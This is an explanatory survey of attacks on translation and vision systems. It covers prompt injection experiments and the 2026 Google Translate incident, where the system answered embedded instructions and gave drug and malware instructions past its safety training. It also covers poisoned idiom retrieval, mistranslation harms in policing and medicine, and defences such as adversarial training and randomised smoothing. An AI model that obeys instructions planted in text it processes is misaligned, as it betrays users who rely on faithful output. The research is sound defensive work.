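Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, measured how often prompt injection makes a language model follow an instruction instead of translating it. They preceded each of 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual knowledge, with a sentence telling the model to answer the question instead of translating it. A correct system would translate both the added sentence and the question.

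BLEU was a bad measure of success here. In one example, a good translation of a question about banned films scored 23, while an answer to the question scored 39 because it repeated more of the reference's wording. The researchers therefore counted an output as a translation if it ended with a question mark. This test is crude, since a model can pass by repeating the question untranslated.

Larger models were sometimes easier to attack. When GPT-3 and InstructGPT, two older OpenAI model families, translated from English into German or French, accuracy peaked at the middle sizes and fell sharply at the largest. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, also got worse with size when it received no example translations. A plausible explanation is that, as the models grew, they improved faster at following instructions than at deciding which ones to follow.

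But size can't be the whole explanation. Two later OpenAI models, as large as the largest older ones, resisted the attack better. Adding a single example translation to the prompt also removed the downward trend in Llama 2. Some apparent declines were not real, because Llama 2 without examples could hardly translate out of English and mostly repeated the question.

Models were also more likely to answer questions written in English instead of translating them. Average accuracy under attack across the models tested was 76 percent from Russian into English but only 51 percent from English into Russian. Without an attack, the figures were 90 and 71 percent. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that text is more distracting in the language a model handles best. The Russian comparison is fairer than those for the other languages, where they also tested Google's T5 models, but only on translation from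 English.

### A test of the competition's systems

Later in 2024, in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun extended the attack to the systems in WMT, an annual machine translation competition. They kept the direct instruction and added four formats that imitate the end of a translation job and the start of a new task. Two used JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. A small OpenAI model classified each output as a translation, an answer or something else.

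The table gives the percentage of outputs that it judged to be answers.

| Attack | General language models | Language models tuned for translation | Commercial online services | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Direct instruction | 46 | 26 | 14 | 22 |
| New task | 39 | 31 | 32 | 30 |
| New task with an example | 36 | 27 | 28 | 23 |
| New task in JSON | 13 | 10 | 6 | 13 |
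| New task in JSON with an example | 22 | 10 | 6 | 14 |

The judge's figures are rough, because it found answers in 6 or 7 percent of cases even without an attack. The last column also includes many networks built only for translation, which were not trained to answer questions, so some of their "answers" may be bad translations.

The online services handled the direct instruction better than the general models did, with 76 percent of outputs judged to be translations compared with 48 percent. Against the plain new-task format, the figures were 49 percent for the online services and 44 percent for the general models. Miceli-Barone and Sun describe the online services as strikingly robust, but this second difference is too small to support much confidence in these commercial products.

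In the earlier benchmark, one example translation had helped Llama 2. The WMT organisers gave every general model four examples, but nearly half of the outputs still answered the question under the direct attack. Tuning a language model on translation data seems to have helped more. The JSON formats produced fewer answers, partly because some outputs were neither translations nor answers. These made up 31 percent of the general models' outputs when the example was included.

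Systems that translated better tended to resist the attacks slightly better. The combined attack score was about 1.6 percentage points lower for each additional ten BLEU points on ordinary questions, and translation quality accounted for only 14 percent of the differences between systems in that score. This doesn't contradict the finding about larger models, since larger models don't always translate better and the two studies used different systems.

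The effect of an attack's language varied between types of system. In Czech-to-Ukrainian and Japanese-to-Chinese translation, English attacks worked better on online services than Czech or Japanese ones, especially in the JSON formats. General models usually resisted English attacks better than those in the source language. A developer who tests attacks in only one language could therefore miss the most effective ones.

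### Google Translate in February 2026

Google began using its Gemini models for text in Google Translate on 12 December 2025. According to *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (Yao, 2025), the rollout began in the United States and India and covered translation between English and nearly 20 languages, in the app and on the web. Google promoted the change mainly as an improvement for idioms and slang, which need more than word-for-word translation.

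Two months later, a Tumblr user called Argumate posted screenshots of Google Translate answering questions instead of translating the whole input. The input combined a question in Chinese with an English instruction to answer it. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the most careful account. It reports that all but one of the tests worked when repeated on 7 February 2026 through a connection in Chicago. One of the questions got an answer about half the time.

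The model obeyed instructions in the text only under narrow conditions. The attack worked when the tester translated from Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic or French into English, but not when translating out of English. Google Translate handled instructions written in French, German or Japanese normally. Rewording an English instruction usually stopped the attack, and the tester could not explain why.

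The fault affected the new Advanced mode, according to Android Authority. Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* advised people to switch to Classic mode, which did not have the fault. According to comments under the LessWrong post, the attack worked on some desktop computers but not on phones, and by 10 February several people could not reproduce it. They may have received a different model, or Google may have changed something. These accounts include no country-by-country tests, so the only firm information about where the fault could occur is the Chicago connection and the initial launch in the United States and India.

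Google had not publicly addressed the fault when Android Central published its report. The tester decided not to report it to Google because the company does not pay rewards for finding prompt injection in its AI products. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) wrote for Google's security team in April that such attacks are not a problem a company can solve once and then forget. Gavish was discussing Google's office software, not this case.

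Many of the answers were harmless, such as the capital of France or the sum of two and two. But according to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, an X user known as Pliny the Liberator obtained instructions for making drugs and malware. He typed the request himself and wanted the forbidden output, so no reader received a false translation. The safety training that would make a chatbot refuse such a request apparently did not work in the translation tool.

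The system's answers, including its claim to be conscious, are also unreliable as evidence about the system. It correctly identified itself as a large language model trained by Google, but it also gave its job as "teacher" and claimed to have a family. The Decoder doesn't trust its claim to be Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some answers contained unfilled blanks, such as a place to insert a hair colour, which suggests that the model was producing typical replies to the questions.

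An instruction would be more serious in somebody else's text, as in the tenant's letter. On a web page, it could alter the translation for every visitor. The tester did not try the attack on web pages, documents or the interface that other software uses. The February reports therefore show that a major commercial translator sometimes followed instructions in its input, but not that anybody could use this to deceive a reader.

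### Wrong help with idioms

Before translating, some systems look up difficult phrases, such as idioms, in a dictionary or on the web and add the meanings they find to the language model's prompt. This step, called retrieval, can introduce an error even if the source text is clean. *Exposing the Cracks* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), published at the AAAI conference in 2026, examined what happens when the retrieved meaning is wrong.

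One example is the Finnish idiom "kankkulan kaivoon", which literally means "to Kankkula's well" but refers to wasted money or effort. The researchers gave models the correct meaning, a scrambled version of it, the literal translation, an irrelevant variation ("to Kankkula's house") or the opposite meaning ("to good use"). They tested up to 200 sentences in each of ten translation directions. Another language model scored each translation from 0 to 3 for how well it conveyed the idiom, and its scores agreed closely with those of three linguists.

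Scrambling the words of a correct meaning did little harm, and the literal translation had little effect. Giving the opposite meaning was worse than giving no help. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the average score was 1.2 without help, 2.3 with the correct meaning and 0.8 with the opposite one. The COMET score, which is meant to track human ratings, rose slightly from 65.3 without help to 66.4 with the opposite meaning, so a developer who relied on it could have concluded that the wrong help had improved the translations.

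The damage was greater for languages with less training data. From French into English, the opposite meaning lowered the score from 1.5 to 0.7. From Hindi, where the model could already interpret fewer idioms, the score fell from 0.8 to 0.3, close to complete failure. The model used the opposite meaning in 68 percent of the French sentences and 74 percent of the Hindi ones. It used the correct meaning in 67 percent of the French sentences, about as often as the opposite one.

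The wrong meaning also made Qwen2.5-7B more confident in its translation of the idiom, so the model's confidence gave no useful warning of the error. Confidence here measures how strongly the model's probabilities favour a word over the alternatives. Attention measurements showed that the model relied more on the retrieved text and less on the idiom itself, whether or not that text was correct.

Extra reasoning made this worse. Qwen3-8B can write out intermediate steps before it translates. When given the opposite meaning, it scored 0.8 without these steps and 0.4 with them. Its reasoning often included a statement that the supplied meaning contradicted the sentence, but the final translation still matched the supplied meaning. Similarly, in the robot experiments with printed signs, GPT-4o identified a collision risk and still output a command to go ahead.

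Sun and colleagues tried several ways to make Qwen2.5-7B less likely to mistranslate when it is given a wrong meaning. One method, CK-PLUG, needs no training and ignores retrieved text that makes the model less certain. The others train the model further on examples in which the supplied meaning is wrong but the translation is right, with or without examples in which the meaning is correct. Each entry below gives the score with the correct meaning, then with the opposite one.

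| Method | French to English | Japanese to English | Hindi to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.5 / 0.7 | 2.4 / 0.9 | 2.1 / 0.3 |
| CK-PLUG | 2.4 / 1.3 | 2.1 / 1.3 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Training with wrong help | 2.2 / 1.8 | 1.9 / 1.4 | 1.7 / 0.8 |
| Training with right and wrong help | 2.3 / 1.7 | 2.0 / 1.4 | 2.0 / 0.7 |

Every method reduced the damage from wrong help but also lost some of the benefit of correct help. CK-PLUG did badly in Hindi because the model had high confidence in its own mistakes. Correct help contradicted those mistakes and lowered the model's confidence, so CK-PLUG discarded the help. Sun and colleagues conclude that languages with little data face the worst trade-off. That is true of CK-PLUG, but the mixed training lost only 0.1 points in Hindi, less than in French or Japanese.

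Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the retrieved meaning is wrong. If $w$ is the share of lookups that return the opposite meaning and the rest are correct, mixed training improves the average French score when

$$2.3(1-w) + 1.7w > 2.5(1-w) + 0.7w$$

This holds when $w$ is more than about 17 percent. The same calculation gives a threshold of 20 percent for Hindi and 44 percent for Japanese. A good dictionary would return the opposite meaning far less often than that, so the training would lower average translation quality. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding reversed meanings might still accept the loss.

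The wrong meanings in this study were synthetic, and nobody attacked a live system. But an attacker would want to put the opposite meaning into a public dictionary or web page that a translation system consults. The system would then mistranslate a source text with no misspelling, hidden character or instruction in it. *Exposing the Cracks* calls for systems that check retrieved text before using it, and *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a translation system more selective about retrieval.

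## What a wrong translation leads to

When a doctor sends a patient home with machine-translated instructions, the doctor usually can't read the translation and the patient often can't read the original, so neither can compare the two. A mistranslated sentence also tends to read as smoothly as a correct one, so the patient has no reason from the wording to ask about it.

A clinician who doesn't know the patient's language could hand over an unreadable translation without noticing. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) found that their volunteer could not read the first Farsi worksheet because it ran from left to right, while Farsi runs from right to left.

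### An arrest over a greeting

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself next to a bulldozer in the West Bank, with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated this as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*. Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement, realised their mistake while interrogating him, and released him after several hours.

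A police spokeswoman confirmed the mistaken arrest and the release to Magid (2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*). Most of the other details come from the newspaper Haaretz, and police would neither confirm nor deny its account (Arab News, 2017, *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian*). Haaretz reported that the officers relied on the automatic translation alone and that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest.

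Nobody made that check, which would have taken seconds. The officers did look at the photograph, which showed a bulldozer on a building site, but it misled them further. A bulldozer there would normally mean very little, but attackers had used bulldozers in the past, so the picture seemed to support the translation.

As far as the reports show, nobody had tampered with the post or the software. An engineering manager at Facebook apologised to the man and his family for an error by its translation systems, but didn't explain the cause. Magid reports that one letter separates the colloquial greeting from "hurt them". Commenters under Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) offered several competing explanations, including that the greeting is dialect and may have been rare in the training data. One reported that Google's translator turned the word into "Become them". If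 that is accurate, a second system would also have been wrong, but the disagreement might have made an officer ask somebody.

### A roadside search and an asylum claim

In another police case, a Kansas highway patrol officer used Google Translate in 2017 to ask Omar Cruz-Zamora, a Spanish speaker, for permission to search his car. The Spanish translation was closer to asking whether the officer could look for the car. The officer found drugs, but in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018) a federal judge excluded them from evidence because Cruz-Zamora had not clearly consented. The prosecution lost its case because of the error, which the court caught only because a defence lawyer had a reason to examine the exact words.

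An asylum applicant may have nobody to check the translation. *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (Deck, 2023), an article on the news site Rest of World, describes a Pashto-speaking woman who told interviewers that she had gone through one event alone. An automated tool had changed "I" to "we" in her written statement, so the two accounts didn't match, and an American court rejected her claim. Uma Mirkhail, a translator who later worked with her, found the error in the documents. This is a single case based on one translator's account, so it doesn't show how often such errors decide claims. Still, asylum officers look for inconsistencies as signs of lying, and a mistranslated pronoun can create one.

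### Take, keep or stop taking

The evidence is much better in medicine, because researchers can translate real instructions and have clinicians judge the results. Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, took 100 sets of instructions (647 sentences) that emergency doctors had typed for individual patients. They ran the instructions through Google Translate, and human translators translated the output back into English. Clinicians then judged whether each sentence had kept its content and, if not, whether the error could cause significant harm.

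Khoong and colleagues found that Google Translate correctly translated 92 percent of sentences in patient instructions into Spanish and 81 percent into Chinese. Clinicians judged 2 percent of all the Spanish sentences and 8 percent of the Chinese ones potentially harmful. Each patient receives a set of about six or seven sentences. If the harmful errors fell at random, about 14 percent of the Spanish sets and 41 percent of the Chinese sets would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in difficult notes, which would lower both figures. The researchers also deliberately included extra notes about medication changes, so their sample may not be typical.

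One doctor told a patient to "hold" a kidney medicine, which in medical English means to stop taking it, until the patient could speak to a kidney specialist. The Spanish translation was an instruction to keep the medicine, and the Chinese was an instruction to keep taking it. The clinicians rated both errors life-threatening. The English was correct, and because both translations were fluent, a patient had no reason to doubt them.

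Typing errors made the translations less accurate, as they did in Belinkov and Bisk's laboratory tests. A doctor who meant "low back strain" typed "stain", and the Google Translate version for the patient described a patch on the back. Among sentences with spelling or grammar mistakes, 41 percent of the Chinese translations were inaccurate, compared with 19 percent of all Chinese translations.

Taira and colleagues tested more languages, using Google Translate to translate 20 common emergency department instructions into seven. They asked 20 native speakers, none of whom worked in health care, to explain what each translation meant, and the volunteers judged 400 translations. The translations kept the original meaning in 94 percent of cases in Spanish, 90 in Tagalog, 82.5 in Korean, 81.7 in Chinese, 77.5 in Vietnamese, 67.5 in Farsi and 55 in Armenian. Only two people judged the Armenian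 translations, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 71 percent. The Spanish and Chinese results nearly match those of Khoong and colleagues, who used professional translators.

Clinicians on Taira and colleagues' team scored severity from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest, and the averages ran from 4.8 for Spanish to 3.4 for Armenian. The team did not report what share of the errors could harm a patient. The strangest errors may be among the less dangerous, because readers can tell that something is wrong. In one Armenian translation of advice on treating pain, "ibuprofen" became "anti-tank missile". A Chinese translation changed Coumadin, a blood thinner, to soybean. A patient whose Coumadin level was too high might believe that advice, give up soybeans and keep taking the drug.

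### Whether newer systems do better

Machine translation of discharge instructions is now mostly accurate in Spanish, and probably in Chinese. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, by Kong, Fernandez, Khoong and colleagues, comes closest to repeating the 2019 test. ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated at least 90 percent of sentences correctly in both languages. *Beyond translation*, a review, reports that in Russian ChatGPT-4 got about 89 percent right and Google Translate about 80 percent. It also puts potentially harmful errors at no more than 6 percent of instruction sets. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate 100 real instructions into Spanish. Reviewers flagged one translation over the word for concussion, but then accepted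 the word as a regional variant.

Machine translation looks much worse in other languages. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) divided 34 real discharge instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 sections. Professional translators scored machine and human versions without knowing which was which. The table gives the share of sections with an error that could harm the patient or impair or delay care.

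| Language | Machine translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

These rates can't be compared with the 8 percent from 2019, because each section is 30 to 80 words long and the definition of harm includes delay alone. The professional column shows that professional human translators also make dangerous errors. Martos and colleagues cite leaving out an instruction to take rescue medication as an example of an error that harms the patient.

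That test used Microsoft's Azure translator, a network built only for translation, which the hospital had preferred to a language model partly for fear of invented text. Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions*, found the same kind of gap with a language model, ChatGPT-4o. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated its Armenian translations 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, against 3.6 for professional ones. Its Somali translations were also poor, while those in Bengali and Spanish were about as good as the professional versions. Bengali is usually classed as a language with little digital text, so a hospital can't safely guess quality from that label alone.

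In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), translators found potentially harmful errors in translations by Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate but none in those by ChatGPT-4. The study tested only four instructions in three languages, so it is a weak basis for preferring one tool.

Translating speech adds another step that can fail. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, read 14 passages of real doctors' speech, hesitations included, into Google Translate's voice mode early in 2026. Across six languages, a clinician who didn't know which versions came from the app found clinically significant errors in 33.3 percent of the app's passages and 4.8 percent of the interpreters'. The app's rate was 14.3 percent for Spanish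 and Vietnamese together and 42.9 percent for Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. They counted errors such as "sciatica" translated as "cyst". The sample was small, at 84 passages per method, and a single clinician made the final judgement.

The most optimistic result comes from the newest models. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translate 22 medical documents into eight languages and back into English. An automatic score of similarity in meaning averaged about 0.95 for Tagalog and Haitian Creole, about the same as for Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese. The scores barely changed when a different model did the back-translation, which suggests they weren't high just because models undid their own mistakes.

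A bigger worry is that such a score, like COMET, can still miss a single reversed instruction, and nobody in this test judged harm. *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools* (2026) describes the same limit in its own method, since researchers can't tell how severe an error is without expert review. The documents were also vaccine statements and cancer leaflets edited for the public, while "hold the kidney medicine" came from a note typed in a busy emergency department. The newest models may well have closed much of the gap for rarer languages, but these scores can't establish that.

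### A rule that requires a human reader

In the United States, a 2024 regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care, already limits this use. A qualified human translator must review machine translations when accuracy is essential, when the source is complex, non-literal or technical, or when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care. Discharge instructions would usually meet at least one of these conditions.

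In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked an older executive order on language access. But an executive order does not by itself repeal a regulation, and Wu and colleagues still described the requirement as binding in April 2026. It is less clear how strictly hospitals follow it. In UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*, Khoong says she has seen some flexibility in how people interpret the requirement.

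The best argument against rigidly requiring review is that a patient generally gets instructions in English if the hospital can't find a reviewer in time. One study found that only 8 percent of patients who preferred another language received written discharge instructions in it. An unreviewed translation should therefore often be compared with instructions the patient can't read at all. This argument works for Spanish but is much weaker for Somali, which had a 92 percent error rate, because a patient given an English page knows that they need help, while a patient told in fluent Somali to do the wrong thing does not. Khoong and colleagues recommended in 2019 that patients also get the English text, with a warning, which would let a relative or pharmacist check the translation against it.

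In the study by Brewster and colleagues, professional linguists took 7.1 minutes on average to correct ChatGPT-4o's drafts, compared with 16.8 minutes to translate from scratch, and raters preferred the corrected versions overall. The saving was much smaller in Armenian (11.2 minutes compared with 13.0), where the drafts needed the most work. The Somali results are more worrying. The linguists spent only 3.9 minutes on drafts that raters had scored poorly, and the corrected texts were less complete and less fluent than professional translations. The linguists may have trusted the machine too much, though the study wasn't designed to explain the result.

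### What an attacker could gain

All of these errors were accidents. The claim that a deliberate mistranslation could get someone arrested or poisoned is an inference from these accidents and from laboratory attacks on translation systems.

In the 2017 arrest, police acted on a false threat created by a mistranslation, and Wallace and colleagues showed that chosen sentences can make commercial translators produce errors. To frame somebody, however, an attacker would need the victim's own words to be mistranslated, and an attacker who controlled the victim's account could post a real threat instead. An attacker who planted examples in the translator's training data would not need access to the account. This method works best on rare phrases, and a dialect greeting might well be one. Nobody has shown that such an attack led to an arrest.

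An attacker would also need unusual access to reverse a medical instruction. Someone who can edit a patient's record can change the dose in English, but the doctor might notice. Corrupting a glossary that the translation system consults would leave the English intact, so only someone who reads the other language could see the change. *Exposing the Cracks* showed that a language model given the opposite meaning of an idiom often adopts it. It did not show this for drug instructions, so the harm to a patient is inferred.

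Evading moderation is the most plausible of the three, because the attacker writes the text. Suppose a platform translates posts into English before software checks them for threats. The attacker can try different wordings on a public translator until one translation looks harmless, while followers can still read the original. Boucher and colleagues showed that hidden characters can disrupt commercial translation in this way. It is unknown whether a real threat has evaded moderation like this, and a platform that checks posts in their original language would not depend on the translation.

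## Defences in the model, the product and the law

Developers can change the network so that fewer inputs fool it, or change the product so that the network's errors do less harm. Researchers have broken most published defences of the first kind, often soon after publication. Product safeguards are less ambitious, and each covers only some failures. European law has begun to require protection against adversarial inputs, but only for certain uses.

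### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the right answers for the altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum represents the attacker's search for the most damaging perturbation, and the outer minimum represents the developer's choice of weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. At each training step, the software runs a short gradient attack on the examples, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. With a ten-step attack, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

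Suppose network A has a loss of 0.1 on ordinary images and 4.6 under the worst perturbation, while network B has losses of 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary training favours A, but adversarial training favours B because its loss under the worst perturbation is lower. B is much harder to fool, but robust networks often do worse on ordinary images. Here, B gives the right label of an ordinary image a probability of about 0.67, compared with 0.90 for A.

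The best networks that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 correctly classified over 89 percent of attacked MNIST digits but only 46 percent of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs. An ordinary network gets about 95 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs right. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that newer robust models do better but are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images, especially in harder datasets.

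*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that object detectors also became less accurate under every adversarial training scheme it reviewed. *LipSSD* (2026) points out that the protection may be narrow, because the training usually depends on one kind of attack and one limit on its size.

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector trained on attacked stop signs. Four kinds of patch defeated it on 9 to 19 percent of stop signs, compared with 38 to 85 percent for an undefended detector. On people, patches succeeded 65 to 68 percent of the time, about as often as without the defence (59 to 69 percent). To protect pedestrians as well as stop signs, a developer would have to train on attacks against both.

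### A record of broken defences

Many defences looked strong until somebody designed an attack for them, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels before the image enters the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. Images that fool the network still exist, but this attack can't find them. An adaptive attacker keeps the rounding when computing the network's output and ignores it when computing the gradient. The resulting direction is only roughly right, but following it for many steps is often enough to fool the network.

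In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine learning conference, that were said to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on hiding useful gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. Some of the seven used randomness, which the researchers overcame by averaging the gradient over many random draws, the same method that produced the 3D-printed turtle. Adversarial training did not rely on hidden gradients, and the researchers' attacks did not invalidate the results claimed for it.

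They also listed signs that a test is too weak. An attack with many steps should do at least as much damage as one with a single step, and an attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. With no limit on the size of the change, an attacker should always succeed, since they could replace the whole image. If a test breaks one of these rules, the attack is probably failing for a reason other than the strength of the defence. Passing doesn't prove that a defence is safe, because the checks can miss some cases of hidden gradients, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

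By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against attacks designed for them, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that still broke all thirteen defences examined. One was a detector of adversarial audio, which transcribed the opening of a recording separately and checked whether the result matched the opening of the full transcript. The attack altered the recording so that the whole was transcribed as the target sentence and the opening alone as the start of that sentence. It fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time. Fooling the detector as well raised the typical peak change only from 41 to 46, on a scale with 65,536 levels.

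Three of the thirteen defences combined several networks, in the hope that no single input would fool them all. One of the three had a reported accuracy of 48 percent under attack. Tramèr and colleagues lowered this to 7 percent, mainly by running a more thorough search of the same kind, and to zero by adding a different method. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because each defence needs an attack designed for it.

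*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that newer defences have not ended this pattern. It adds that even when a defence stops 95 percent of attempts, attackers can still try many variants and check them in private. If the attempts were independent, 20 of them would give a 64 percent chance of at least one success. This matters most for online services that anyone can query, and less for attacks such as stickers on road signs, which the attacker usually can't test on the victim's car first.

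### A guarantee based on noise

Randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical proof, so within its limits no cleverer attack can break it. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the network $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c P(f(x + \varepsilon) = c), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

A small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can change only a little, however the network behaves. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the label stays the same under every perturbation smaller than

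$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p_A$ is the winning label's share of the vote, and $p_B$ is the runner-up's. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the shares are 90 and 10 percent, $R$ is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. A perturbation of size 0.3 would leave the winning share at 75 percent or more, so the label would still win.

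The table gives the results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system labels correctly and for which no perturbation up to the given size can change the label. The size of a perturbation here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

| Size of perturbation | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
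|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Stronger noise allows larger guarantees but also hides details that the network needs. The method is also slow, since a vote among 100 copies requires 100 runs of the network. Because the system estimates the vote from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the developer can reduce by using more copies.

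The guarantee covers only changes up to the certified size, which excludes some that look natural or affect only a small part of the image. In a 224 by 224 colour photograph, brightening every pixel by one level out of 255 is invisible but has a size of about 1.5. A patch that covers 1 percent of the same photograph and changes each value there by half its range has a size of about 19, far larger than any in the table. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" on certified defences that uses natural-looking changes larger than the certified size, so the proof remains correct but doesn't apply to them.

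Cohen and colleagues certified a single label per image. A detector's list of boxes or a recogniser's transcript would need a different proof, and nobody can add this kind of noise directly to words. In July 2026, *LipSSD* still described certified defences for object detection as early-stage.

### Covering half the picture

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) presents a certified defence against patches that hide objects. The software draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it covers one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides. Unless a patch is very large, at least one line misses it, so covering the patch's side of that line leaves the detector with only untouched pixels. A final step merges duplicate boxes without letting false ones remove the object.

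The researchers measured the guarantee by checking every possible patch position for each object in the test images. If the detector could always find the object from an untouched part of the image, no patch of that size could hide it, even if the attacker knew the whole defence. The table gives the share of objects with this guarantee in the version built on the Swin detector. The patch is a square covering 1 percent of the image, about 55 by 55 pixels in a 640 by 480 photograph.

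| Position of the patch | PASCAL VOC | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 68.0% | 34.9% |
| Close to the object | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| On the object | 22.5% | 11.7% |

An earlier certified defence, DetectorGuard (2021), guaranteed detection of only 10.4 and 2.4 percent of objects when patches were placed on them, and did not guarantee that they would be labelled correctly. ObjectSeeker improved on this while lowering accuracy on images without patches by only about one percentage point.

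However, most attacks on signs, clothes and cars place the patch on the object, where the guarantee is weakest because the detector must recognise the object from the part that remains visible. The main test also counted a box as correct if it had the right label and touched the object, so a car might detect a pedestrian without locating them accurately. The guarantee covers only a single patch, and it does not cover attacks that make the detector report objects that aren't there.

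Speed is the main obstacle to using ObjectSeeker in a car. In tests by Wu and colleagues, it took about 97 times as long as an ordinary detector. A small computer that normally processes 67 images a second would process fewer than one with ObjectSeeker.

### A detector that changes with every image

AdROD, which Wu and colleagues published in August 2026, offers no proof of robustness but runs much faster than ObjectSeeker. For each camera image, a second network uses random numbers to make small changes to a standard detector's weights, producing ten slightly different detectors. Each detector receives the image with its pixels shuffled within small blocks, in an order set by the same random numbers, and is trained to handle this shuffling. These differences make a patch designed for one detector less likely to fool the others.

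Keeping every box that any of the ten detectors produces would add many false ones. Wu and colleagues found that the detectors' outputs differed most for objects under attack, because a patch suppressed the object in some detectors but not in others, and differed less for ordinary false boxes. AdROD therefore keeps a low-confidence box only if it is among those for which the outputs differ most. AdROD-II, a version that uses less computation, runs only the usual detector until a tracked object suddenly disappears and stays missing for three images, then starts the others.

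Wu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the object, mislabelled it or placed the box badly. With patches pasted into photographs, AdROD lowered the success rate of one strong stop sign attack from 72.8 to 19.5 percent. It lowered the rates for attacks on cars from 87–91 percent to 25–29 percent. Its mean average precision on unaltered images was 54.1 percent, compared with 56.2 percent for the ordinary detector.

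In the researchers' own outdoor test, a printed patch fooled the ordinary detector in every image taken from 4 to 8 metres away. Over the whole approach, it fooled AdROD in 2.5 percent of images and AdROD-II in 5.8 percent. In a third-party vehicle security challenge, two patches fooled the ordinary detector in 76 and 72 percent of images, AdROD in 31 and 22 percent, and AdROD-II in about 34 percent. These rates match whole numbers of successes in 29 and 32 images, so the sample may have been very small. Even so, the patches fooled AdROD around ten times as often as in the researchers' own test, which suggests that the better result depends heavily on the conditions.

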